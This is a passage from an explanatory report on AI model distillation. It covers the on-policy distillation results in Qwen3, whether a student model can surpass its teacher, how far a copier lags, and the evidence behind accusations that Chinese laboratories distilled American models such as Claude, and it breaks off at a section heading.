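Alibaba used on-policy distillation to make the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, as Yang, Li and colleagues describe in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Only the largest models went through all four stages of post-training. Alibaba first trained the smaller ones, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, on text generated by larger Qwen3 models. It then had them generate their own answers and trained them to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

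The team compared this second phase with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on the teachers' text, and used only mathematics and programming problems. The table shows scores in per cent, with pass@64 in brackets.

| Qwen3-8B | Teachers' text only | Teachers' text, then reinforcement learning | Teachers' text, then on-policy distillation |
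|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (90.0) | 67.6 (90.0) | 74.4 (93.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 (83.3) | 55.5 (83.3) | 65.5 (86.7) |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for the second phase | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results on every test with a tenth of the computing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the saving to the amount of information in each attempt. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, while the teacher gives a signal for every token, and an answer can have thousands of tokens. Running the teacher also adds little computing time. In a similar set-up in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), most of the time went into generating the student's text, and processing that text with three models instead of one made each step only 20 per cent slower.

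As in DeepSeek's comparison, the student's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, whose ability came partly from its own reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on the results of reinforcement learning with little compute, but it can't produce them in the first place.

The Qwen team also concludes from the pass@64 scores that distillation expanded what the student could solve and reinforcement learning did not. This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on a teacher's text expands what a model can solve more efficiently than reinforcement learning does. But the evidence is thin. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the increases from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent are each one more problem solved.

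The improvement on a single attempt is much larger, and it was useful enough for Alibaba to reuse the recipe. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also process images.

### Why an outsider lacks the probabilities

Both methods need the teacher's probabilities, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed models' APIs don't provide them. Even the less demanding version of on-policy distillation needs more than ordinary API access, because the provider would have to accept text the student wrote and return the teacher's probability for each token in it.

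A customer could try to estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking for many continuations of the same text, but this would take an enormous number of requests. Measuring a probability of 1 per cent to within about a tenth of its value takes some 10,000 samples for each position in an answer.

Different vocabularies are a further obstacle, even for someone who has the teacher's weights. If one model treats "Canberra" as a single token and another splits it in two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) presents a way to convert them. The conversion is quick when the student's vocabulary is part of the teacher's. In the general case, finding one token's probability took about half a second. At that speed, scoring a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would take well over an hour without parallel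 processing.

Some methods imitate on-policy distillation with text alone. Song and Zheng describe one where the teacher continues answers that the student has begun, so the examples start from the student's own mistakes. In another, a separate model learns to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded when its answers pass for the teacher's. The checklist method of Hong and colleagues is another such method. These rewards adapt as the student changes, but they score whole answers, so they lack the token-by-token signal that let Qwen3 train with so little compute.

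The barrier applies only to closed models. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-32B and read its full probabilities, so a rival can use every method in this section with an open teacher. But it can't apply them to a closed model that is stronger than the open ones.

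## Whether a student can equal or surpass its teacher

Most of the students described so far scored below their teachers, but some kinds of training can produce a student better than its teacher. The simple argument that a student can at best equal its teacher holds only under narrow conditions, which these kinds of training don't meet. It is harder for a rival to overtake the company whose models it copies, because that company keeps improving them.

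### The argument for a ceiling

As before, q(y) is the teacher's probability of giving answer y, p(y) is the student's, and r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Output imitation and probability distillation both reach their lowest loss when p(y) equals q(y) for every answer. A student that got there would be right exactly as often as its teacher:

expected score = Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ q(y) r(y)

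A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have the same pass@k as the teacher for every k. It would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes, since avoiding them would increase its loss.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a student that perfectly imitates several teachers can't outscore the best of them if each training answer comes from a teacher picked at random. The student learns the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores. For example, teachers that score 40 and 60 per cent produce a student that scores 50 per cent.

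Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, came close to testing the ideal case. They used reinforcement learning to turn a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters into two teachers, one for mathematics and one for programming. They then trained the original model by on-policy distillation from each teacher. In mathematics, the student's average score rose from 15.4 to 46.5 per cent, compared with 46.0 for the teacher. In programming, it rose from 52.4 to 60.8 per cent, compared with 61.2 for the teacher.

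That student had the same size and pre-training as its teachers. When the same 4-billion-parameter model learned from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 42.6 per cent in mathematics, far below the teacher's 59.7. Many students therefore cannot match their teacher.

The argument applies to a student that trains on everything the teacher writes, learns from nothing else and picks its answers in the same way as the teacher. Here, "the teacher" means the model as it was when it wrote the training data.

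### Answering more consistently than the teacher

A student that copies its teacher's probabilities exactly can still be right more often than the teacher if it samples at a lower temperature, which favours its most probable answers. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and spreads the other 60 per cent evenly over 30 wrong answers. A student with the same probabilities is always right if it always gives its most probable answer. This works only when the teacher's mistakes vary. If the teacher gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the student would always give that wrong answer.

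Zhang and colleagues tested whether a student can surpass its teachers by training small models to predict moves in human chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another only games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500 when the sampling temperature was near zero. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the team links to a lack of diversity in its training data.

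When the teacher is a language model, its owner can also lower its temperature, which isn't possible with human players. A fair comparison therefore uses the same temperature for teacher and student, and much of this advantage disappears.

### Selecting answers and aiming past the teacher

A buyer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers. If a teacher solves a problem on half its attempts, a buyer who asks four times gets at least one correct solution 94 per cent of the time. A student that perfectly imitated only the correct solutions would solve these problems every time. It is uncertain how far this improvement would extend to new problems. Guha's team found no gain from removing wrong answers, but its students were mostly far below their teachers, so the teachers' mistakes probably weren't what limited them.

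In the 2026 paper *Dr. OPD*, the student writes its own attempts, and their correctness determines which of the teacher's signals it follows more closely. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 35.0 in mathematics, higher than its 4-billion-parameter teacher. Plain on-policy distillation left a substantial gap between student and teacher.

Yang and colleagues changed the target instead. They measured how the teacher's probabilities differ from those of a reference model, by default the student before training, and pushed the student further in the same direction:

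log p(y) = log q(y) + (λ − 1) × (log q(y) − log p₀(y))

p₀ is the reference model, and setting λ to 1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the student gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gave it 0.80. With λ at 1.25, the target rises to about 0.87 once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The method helps if the training that improved the teacher stopped too soon. With λ at 1.25, a student the same size as its teacher averaged 48.0 per cent in mathematics, 2 points above the teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9. Raising λ to 1.5 risked making training unstable. A 4-billion-parameter student trained with the method still scored well below its 30-billion-parameter teacher, at 45.3 per cent against 59.7.

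*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that a student with 8 billion parameters, trained with another variant, surpassed the same large teacher, averaging 76.1 per cent on six tests against the teacher's 73.8. The difference in size is misleading because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the student does more calculation per token.

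An API customer can filter answers, but these modified forms of on-policy distillation need the teacher's probabilities.

### Combining several teachers

The average of several teachers can't beat the best of them, but a developer can choose a different teacher for each kind of question. Suppose one teacher scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in programming, and another scores 50 in mathematics and 90 in programming. A student that learns each subject from the stronger teacher could score 90 in both. It would then beat each teacher overall, though it would only match each one in that teacher's stronger subject.

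*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this method in a model with 309 billion parameters. The developers trained specialist teachers, mostly by reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to combine them into one student. On eight of 12 benchmarks, the student beat the best teacher for that benchmark, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. It scored lower on the other four, by as much as 6.3 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. By default, the method also adds rewards from other sources, such as checks of correctness, so imitation alone may not explain the gains.

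Merging can also lose much of the teachers' ability. In *P²-MOPD* (2026), specialist teachers averaged 72.0 in their own subjects, while four methods of merging them produced students that averaged 66.4 to 70.3. With a weaker base model, the teachers averaged 59.7, but the plain method raised the student's average only from 38.1 to 40.4.

A rival can do a simpler version of this with text alone, by buying text on mathematics from one company and on programming from another. If its model learns both well, it could be better overall than either supplier's model.

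### Students the same size as their teachers

The best-known case of students surpassing their teachers predates today's language models. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained image classifiers, then trained new networks of the same design to match the classifiers' probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, all four students of one design made fewer errors than their teachers. The largest, trained without the true labels, had an error rate of 16.00 per cent, compared with its teacher's 16.87 per cent. Repeating the process brought further gains that levelled off after a few generations. On the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

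The ceiling argument applies to a student that matches its teacher on every possible input. These students learned to match their teachers on the training images, where the teachers were almost always right, and could still behave differently on new images. Learning from the teachers' probabilities may have made the students less prone to memorising the training set. All four students still beat their teachers when the researchers shuffled the probabilities of the wrong categories, so some of the benefit did not come from information about which categories look alike.

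Two small language models also improved, one from a perplexity of 71.87 to 68.56, but only when trained on the real next words as well as the teacher's probabilities. A later review, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), adds that success depends heavily on the design of the network, and that combining several generations of students works no better than combining the same number of networks trained from scratch.

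Recent language models show similar gains. As described earlier, Lu and Liu found that even weaker teachers can help a student during pre-training. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) describes a teacher built from the student model itself. For three of four models, the student outscored its teacher in both mathematics and programming. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the student scored 59.3 in mathematics and the teacher 57.2. These gains are small, and none would let a rival overtake a much stronger model.

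### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher because its rewards don't depend on the teacher. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on data that included answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1 with 671 billion parameters. They then ran reinforcement learning on one kind of task after another. The table shows single-attempt scores in per cent.

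| Test | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

After fine-tuning, the student was 10 points behind its teacher in contest programming, and reinforcement learning then put it 1.3 points ahead. Distillation probably still contributed to this result, given the earlier evidence that it widens the range of problems a model can later learn to solve. Reinforcement learning added little on the two tests that rely most on knowledge, where the student stayed 8 to 11 points behind.

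So whether this student surpassed its teacher depends on the mix of tasks. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) states that a student surpasses its teacher overall when its advantage on the inputs it handles better outweighs its deficit on the rest. If the tasks were only questions like those in LiveCodeBench and GPQA, about 90 per cent would have to be programming questions for this student to do better overall.

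### A smaller model released later

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models are smaller than its Opus models, but Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Sonnet was once the company's flagship, ahead of Opus. He thinks this was with Sonnet 3.5 and credits much of it to good internal distillation from Opus, though he gives no source. He compares saying that a distilled Chinese model could never surpass the best American models to saying that Sonnet could never beat Opus. He considers such a result unlikely but possible, and says it depends a lot on release times.

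A later model can benefit from better data and training methods developed since its teacher's release. But Sonnet's teacher may not have been the public Opus. Lambert notes that leading laboratories keep some models for internal use to generate training data, so Sonnet may have surpassed the public Opus while still trailing its teacher. Anthropic also had full access to its own teacher, which a rival would not have.

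### How far behind a copier stays

A rival can start copying a public model only after its release. Suppose the rival needs two months to collect the model's answers and three months to train on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also uses three months for an illustrative training run. If the rival starts on each new model as soon as the leader releases it, and every copy exactly equals its teacher, each copy still appears five months after the original.

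| Leader's release interval | Rival level with leader | One model behind | Two models behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | never | 1 month in 3 | 2 months in 3 |
| 4 months | never | 3 months in 4 | 1 month in 4 |
| 6 months | 1 month in 6 | 5 months in 6 | never |
| 12 months | 7 months in 12 | 5 months in 12 | never |

The rival draws level only when the leader takes longer to release a new model than the rival takes to copy the old one. The average gap does not depend on the release interval, however, as long as the leader improves at the same yearly rate:

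average gap = leader's progress per year × delay in years

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A five-month delay therefore means an average gap of 5.8 points. That is somewhat more than the 4.4-point gain from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, which came out four months later.

The rival would overtake the leader on average only if its own training added more than 5.8 points to what it copied. It would have to add more if the copy were imperfect, or if it wanted to match the leader's unreleased models. If the leader holds each model back for three months, the gap to those models is 9.3 points.

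### When copying narrows the gap

Epoch AI points out that a technique narrows the gap between a leader and a follower only if it helps the follower more. If the leader has ten times as much computing power and both sides find a way to halve the computing power training needs, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. New algorithms often don't narrow the gap, because leaders also invent them and can read what followers publish.

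Distillation is more one-sided, since a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut that compute fourfold, a tenfold compute gap would effectively shrink to 2.5-fold. If the leader also doubled its own efficiency by distilling its internal models, the gap would be fivefold.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for this estimate is patchy. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

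### Catching up without copying

Some of a follower's progress would happen anyway, because a given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to reach. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. An OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

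If costs fall 13-fold a year, a level of capability that only the leader can afford today will cost a tenth as much in about 11 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could then reach it without copying. Copying within five months would therefore save the follower about six months.

This is a rough guide, because the estimate covers the cost of running models rather than training them, and both models in the example came from OpenAI. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of only 3.2-fold a year for AIME 2024, which would lengthen the wait to two years.

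Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Many open models train partly on other models' answers, so copying has already shortened this lag somewhat.

Falling costs alone don't close the gap between leaders and followers. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models also become cheaper at any given level of performance. Followers match the leaders' older models while the leaders develop new ones.

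### What a follower still has to supply

A follower needs its own pre-training, or an open base model that someone else has paid to pre-train. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers trained it on about 27 trillion tokens before post-training. For reinforcement learning, they collected 120,000 programming tasks for the model to practise on, built software that prepares a working environment for each, and ran more than 10,000 environments at once. A teacher's answers can't replace these tasks and environments, because the student has to make its own attempts.

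Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers use much of their computing power for experiments, which they still seem to need when they copy another model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that even some developers with far smaller budgets spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

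## How much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation

A laboratory that copies another company's model still has to do its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. The leading Chinese laboratories do both, and Anthropic and the US government accuse them of also collecting American models' answers on a very large scale. Their best models now trail the American ones by a few months. No laboratory has published a comparison showing how much weaker its models would be without distillation, or how much later they would have appeared, so the evidence on how much they owe to it is indirect.

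### What Anthropic has counted

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought Claude's skill at coding and at using software tools over many steps. DeepSeek asked Claude for reasoning and had it grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

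Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
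| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax in September but gave no counts for them. It had earlier given a figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter to US lawmakers reported by Lawfare. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

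Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic writes that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and saved at least some of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude as a teacher, but also had it help build software for reinforcement learning and do research on model design. A laboratory can gain a lot from such help, but the gain comes from better training software, so it is little evidence of what a student model can learn from a teacher's text.

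### From exchanges to tokens

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects used the February counts to estimate roughly how many tokens the exchanges contained. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For the 16.4 million exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot, that gives 164 to 410 billion tokens, which he rounded to 150 to 400 billion. He called this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

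Lambert's estimate for both companies together is still small compared with pre-training. It equals 1 to 2.6 per cent of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2, its main model of 2025. Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company separately.

| Count | Tokens | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, February | 34–85 billion | 0.2–0.5% of Kimi K2's |
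| Moonshot, September | 230–575 billion | 1.5–3.7% of Kimi K2's |
| Alibaba, September | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 4–10% of Qwen3's |

The amount of distinct text may be far smaller. When a model works as an agent, each new request usually includes the whole session so far. If a session has 50 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens, the average exchange contains 25,500 tokens, of which only 1,000 are new. If all of Lambert's 400 billion tokens came from sessions like this, they would contain only about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, a little less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away paying traffic from distillers amounting to trillions of tokens. That makes totals of this size plausible, but traffic counts also include repeated text.

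The share of training text that a teacher wrote does not determine how much that text matters. Olmo 3 7B's mid-training was only 1.7 per cent of the size of its pre-training, yet it more than doubled the model's average score in mathematics. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, tripling the data by recording more attempts at the same tasks made no measurable difference. Text that a teacher writes as a grader may never enter the training set, but it can affect every update in reinforcement learning. The information limit derived earlier is too high to help. At one bit per token, even 16 billion tokens could carry 2 gigabytes, thousands of times what Olmo 3 7B needed for its best score on grade-school mathematics.

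### The claim that distillation is the core

The strongest claim comes from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, they called distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that it greatly shortens these companies' development time and lowers their costs. In February, Anthropic had made the more moderate claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

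The agencies infer that distillation is important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference has some merit, because companies would hardly keep up millions of exchanges a day if they gained nothing from them. But a company will also pay for something that saves it only a few weeks, so the scale of the campaigns doesn't show how large the gain is. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has quantified distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry.

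The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the final training of DeepSeek-V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. But if the agencies mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, that is unlikely to be the main omission. At GPT-4o's list price in late 2024 of $10 per million output tokens, another $5.6 million would have bought 560 billion tokens, more than Lambert's estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot combined.

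### Teachers that came too late

The advisory's dates also don't fit the original V3 and R1. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least nine of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The claim makes more sense if "R1 and V3" includes the later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names.

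| DeepSeek model | Release | Listed teachers that had newly become available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out models that appeared only days or weeks before a DeepSeek release, since DeepSeek would have had little time to use them. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came out six days before R1-0528. The table also leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI product names. "GPT-4 Nano" is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025, and "GPT-4 Mini" could be GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Three of the listed teachers, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period in which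 the agencies say DeepSeek used them.

This matters because the original R1 did more than any other model to establish DeepSeek's reputation, and its reasoning almost certainly didn't come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, since GPT-4o was far weaker than R1 at contest mathematics. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, would be a more plausible source. Lambert recalls that around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking OpenAI's reasoning traces. But the agencies don't list o1 among DeepSeek's teachers, so their advisory does little to support that accusation.

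Moonshot also had little time for distillation. The agencies say that it took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That left 37 days to collect the text, train on it and test the result. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its pre-training very probably began well before June. Text from Fable 5 could therefore have contributed only to the last stages of training, after Moonshot had built the base model, though it may still have improved the finished model considerably.

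### Reasons to doubt that distillation is decisive

Lambert agrees that distillation can be very useful. He expects it to bring massive gains in skills for which a laboratory has no training process of its own, and he sees it as a way for companies short of chips to buy computing indirectly. But he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. Adding a teacher's text to an existing training process is a research problem, and researchers have often seen it make the student worse. He also thinks the laboratories' published work shows excellent infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

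DeepSeek's own results in contest mathematics fit the more sceptical argument described earlier, that a teacher's text does little more than get reinforcement learning started. R1-Zero, trained without example traces, scored only 1.9 points below R1 on AIME 2024. A teacher's traces seem nearly unnecessary for this kind of problem when the base model is as strong as DeepSeek's.

The argument is weaker for agentic skills, which most of the laboratories wanted from Claude. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, reinforcement learning alone improved a small model only a little, but it helped much more after the model was fine-tuned on a teacher's traces. A much larger model would probably succeed more often at the start and so depend less on the traces. Still, having good examples of agents at work early on may save a laboratory a good deal of time.

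The same sceptics compare distillation with paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as American laboratories do. They argue that Chinese laboratories take such material from models because it costs less, and could hire experts instead if they had to.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, also thinks that distillation is mainly a way to get data. After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, he reported that China has no developed industry selling expert-written training data to AI companies. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. In his view, independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore use distillation as a shortcut, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. He expects that losing access to American models would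 set some laboratories back temporarily.

Anthropic's later figures don't fit this division well. The heaviest user by far was Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, and Xiaomi was also on the list. Xu had accepted that large companies might also distil, but he thought they needed it much less. Alibaba's online shops and cloud services may produce plenty of data, but not necessarily worked examples of long programming tasks. Xu's broader point about the shortage of expert-written data could still be right.

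Others take a position in between. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He writes in his summary that distillation has become "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, but in his conclusion he calls its role "not decisive". Both can be true if the laboratories needed distillation to advance as fast as they did, but distillation alone was not enough to build a strong model.

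### Evidence from the models, and replies from China

Cheung also cites a study in which researchers, including academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, prompted Chinese models for signs of where their training data came from. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This is good evidence that the models were trained on text from American models, but weak evidence of deliberate copying, because such text is common on the web and DeepSeek's pre-training data included some of it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's text, and a student trained on that text can reproduce the pattern. Both kinds of evidence can show that a student was trained on another model's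 text, but not how much that text improved it.

The companies have said little in public about the accusations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about Anthropic's February post, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Chinese academics have mostly replied on law and policy. Han Shuo, a legal scholar whose work Cheung describes, argues that American companies' terms against distillation are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects a text's expression, while distillation copies a model's capabilities. Han proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the owners object. A commentary from Fudan University argues that US policy is meant to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.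 These arguments concern whether distillation should be allowed, not how much the laboratories gained from it.

### Laboratories that avoid other companies' models

A comparison with laboratories that don't distil should be more informative. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) describes a report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to distil rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have named ByteDance. Models from several smaller Chinese laboratories that they did name have since overtaken ByteDance's.

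ByteDance has more money and user data than those rivals, so its lag is some of the best evidence that distillation helps. It also suggests that Zhang expected distillation to help. But ByteDance is only one company, and its models may have fallen behind for other reasons, such as a focus on consumer products or the loss of key researchers. It is also unclear from the report of a ban how strictly ByteDance enforced it, or how far behind its models are.

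But Microsoft has shown that a company can reach very strong mathematical reasoning without a teacher. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 without text from other companies' models, apart from whatever remained in its web data, and the model scored 9.5 points higher on AIME 2025 than R1-0528 had about a year earlier. However, Microsoft has far more computing power than any Chinese laboratory, and contest mathematics is the area where reinforcement learning most easily replaces a teacher, because a program can check the answers.

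Among the accused laboratories, those that collected more from Claude did not consistently build better models. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot in the February count, and Alibaba had more than six times as many in the September count. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third at its release on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and the laboratories differ in size. But if their success depended mainly on distillation, the amount each collected should correlate more closely with the quality of its models.

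### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

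This history is hard to explain by distillation alone. The gap was narrowest when only two or three of DeepSeek's listed teachers existed, and it widened during 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba were all distilling American models. The American laboratories were also improving at different speeds, so the gap reflects more than Chinese progress. SCSP says of the whole chart that "convergence does not establish causation."

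At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 5 points correspond to about four months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at the usual pace. The two measures differ because the frontier advances in jumps. Just after a big American release, a follower can be many points behind a model that is only a few weeks old.

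Some observers arrived at a much smaller figure for Kimi K3 in the same way. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. If Fable 5 was the first American model to beat K3, the lag was just over five weeks when K3 was announced. But Anthropic had already given selected organisations a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. If that model was also better than K3, the lag was more than three months.

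In Moonshot's own tests, K3 looks competitive with the leading model but not equal to it. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Lambert cautions that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently from American ones, which makes their models look somewhat closer to American models than they are.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage depends on the scale used, so it can make a gap look smaller than it is. For example, K3 scores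 3 per cent below Fable 5 on the Capabilities Index, a difference of about four months of progress at the frontier.

Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for models on public sale in mid-2026. American companies have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and have others they haven't released. Four months is also close to the five-month delay in the earlier example of a rival that copies each new model perfectly. But a follower with little more than a tenth of the leader's computing budget could fall equally far behind without copying, so we can't tell from the length of the lag whether copying is happening.

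### The restrictions of October 2026

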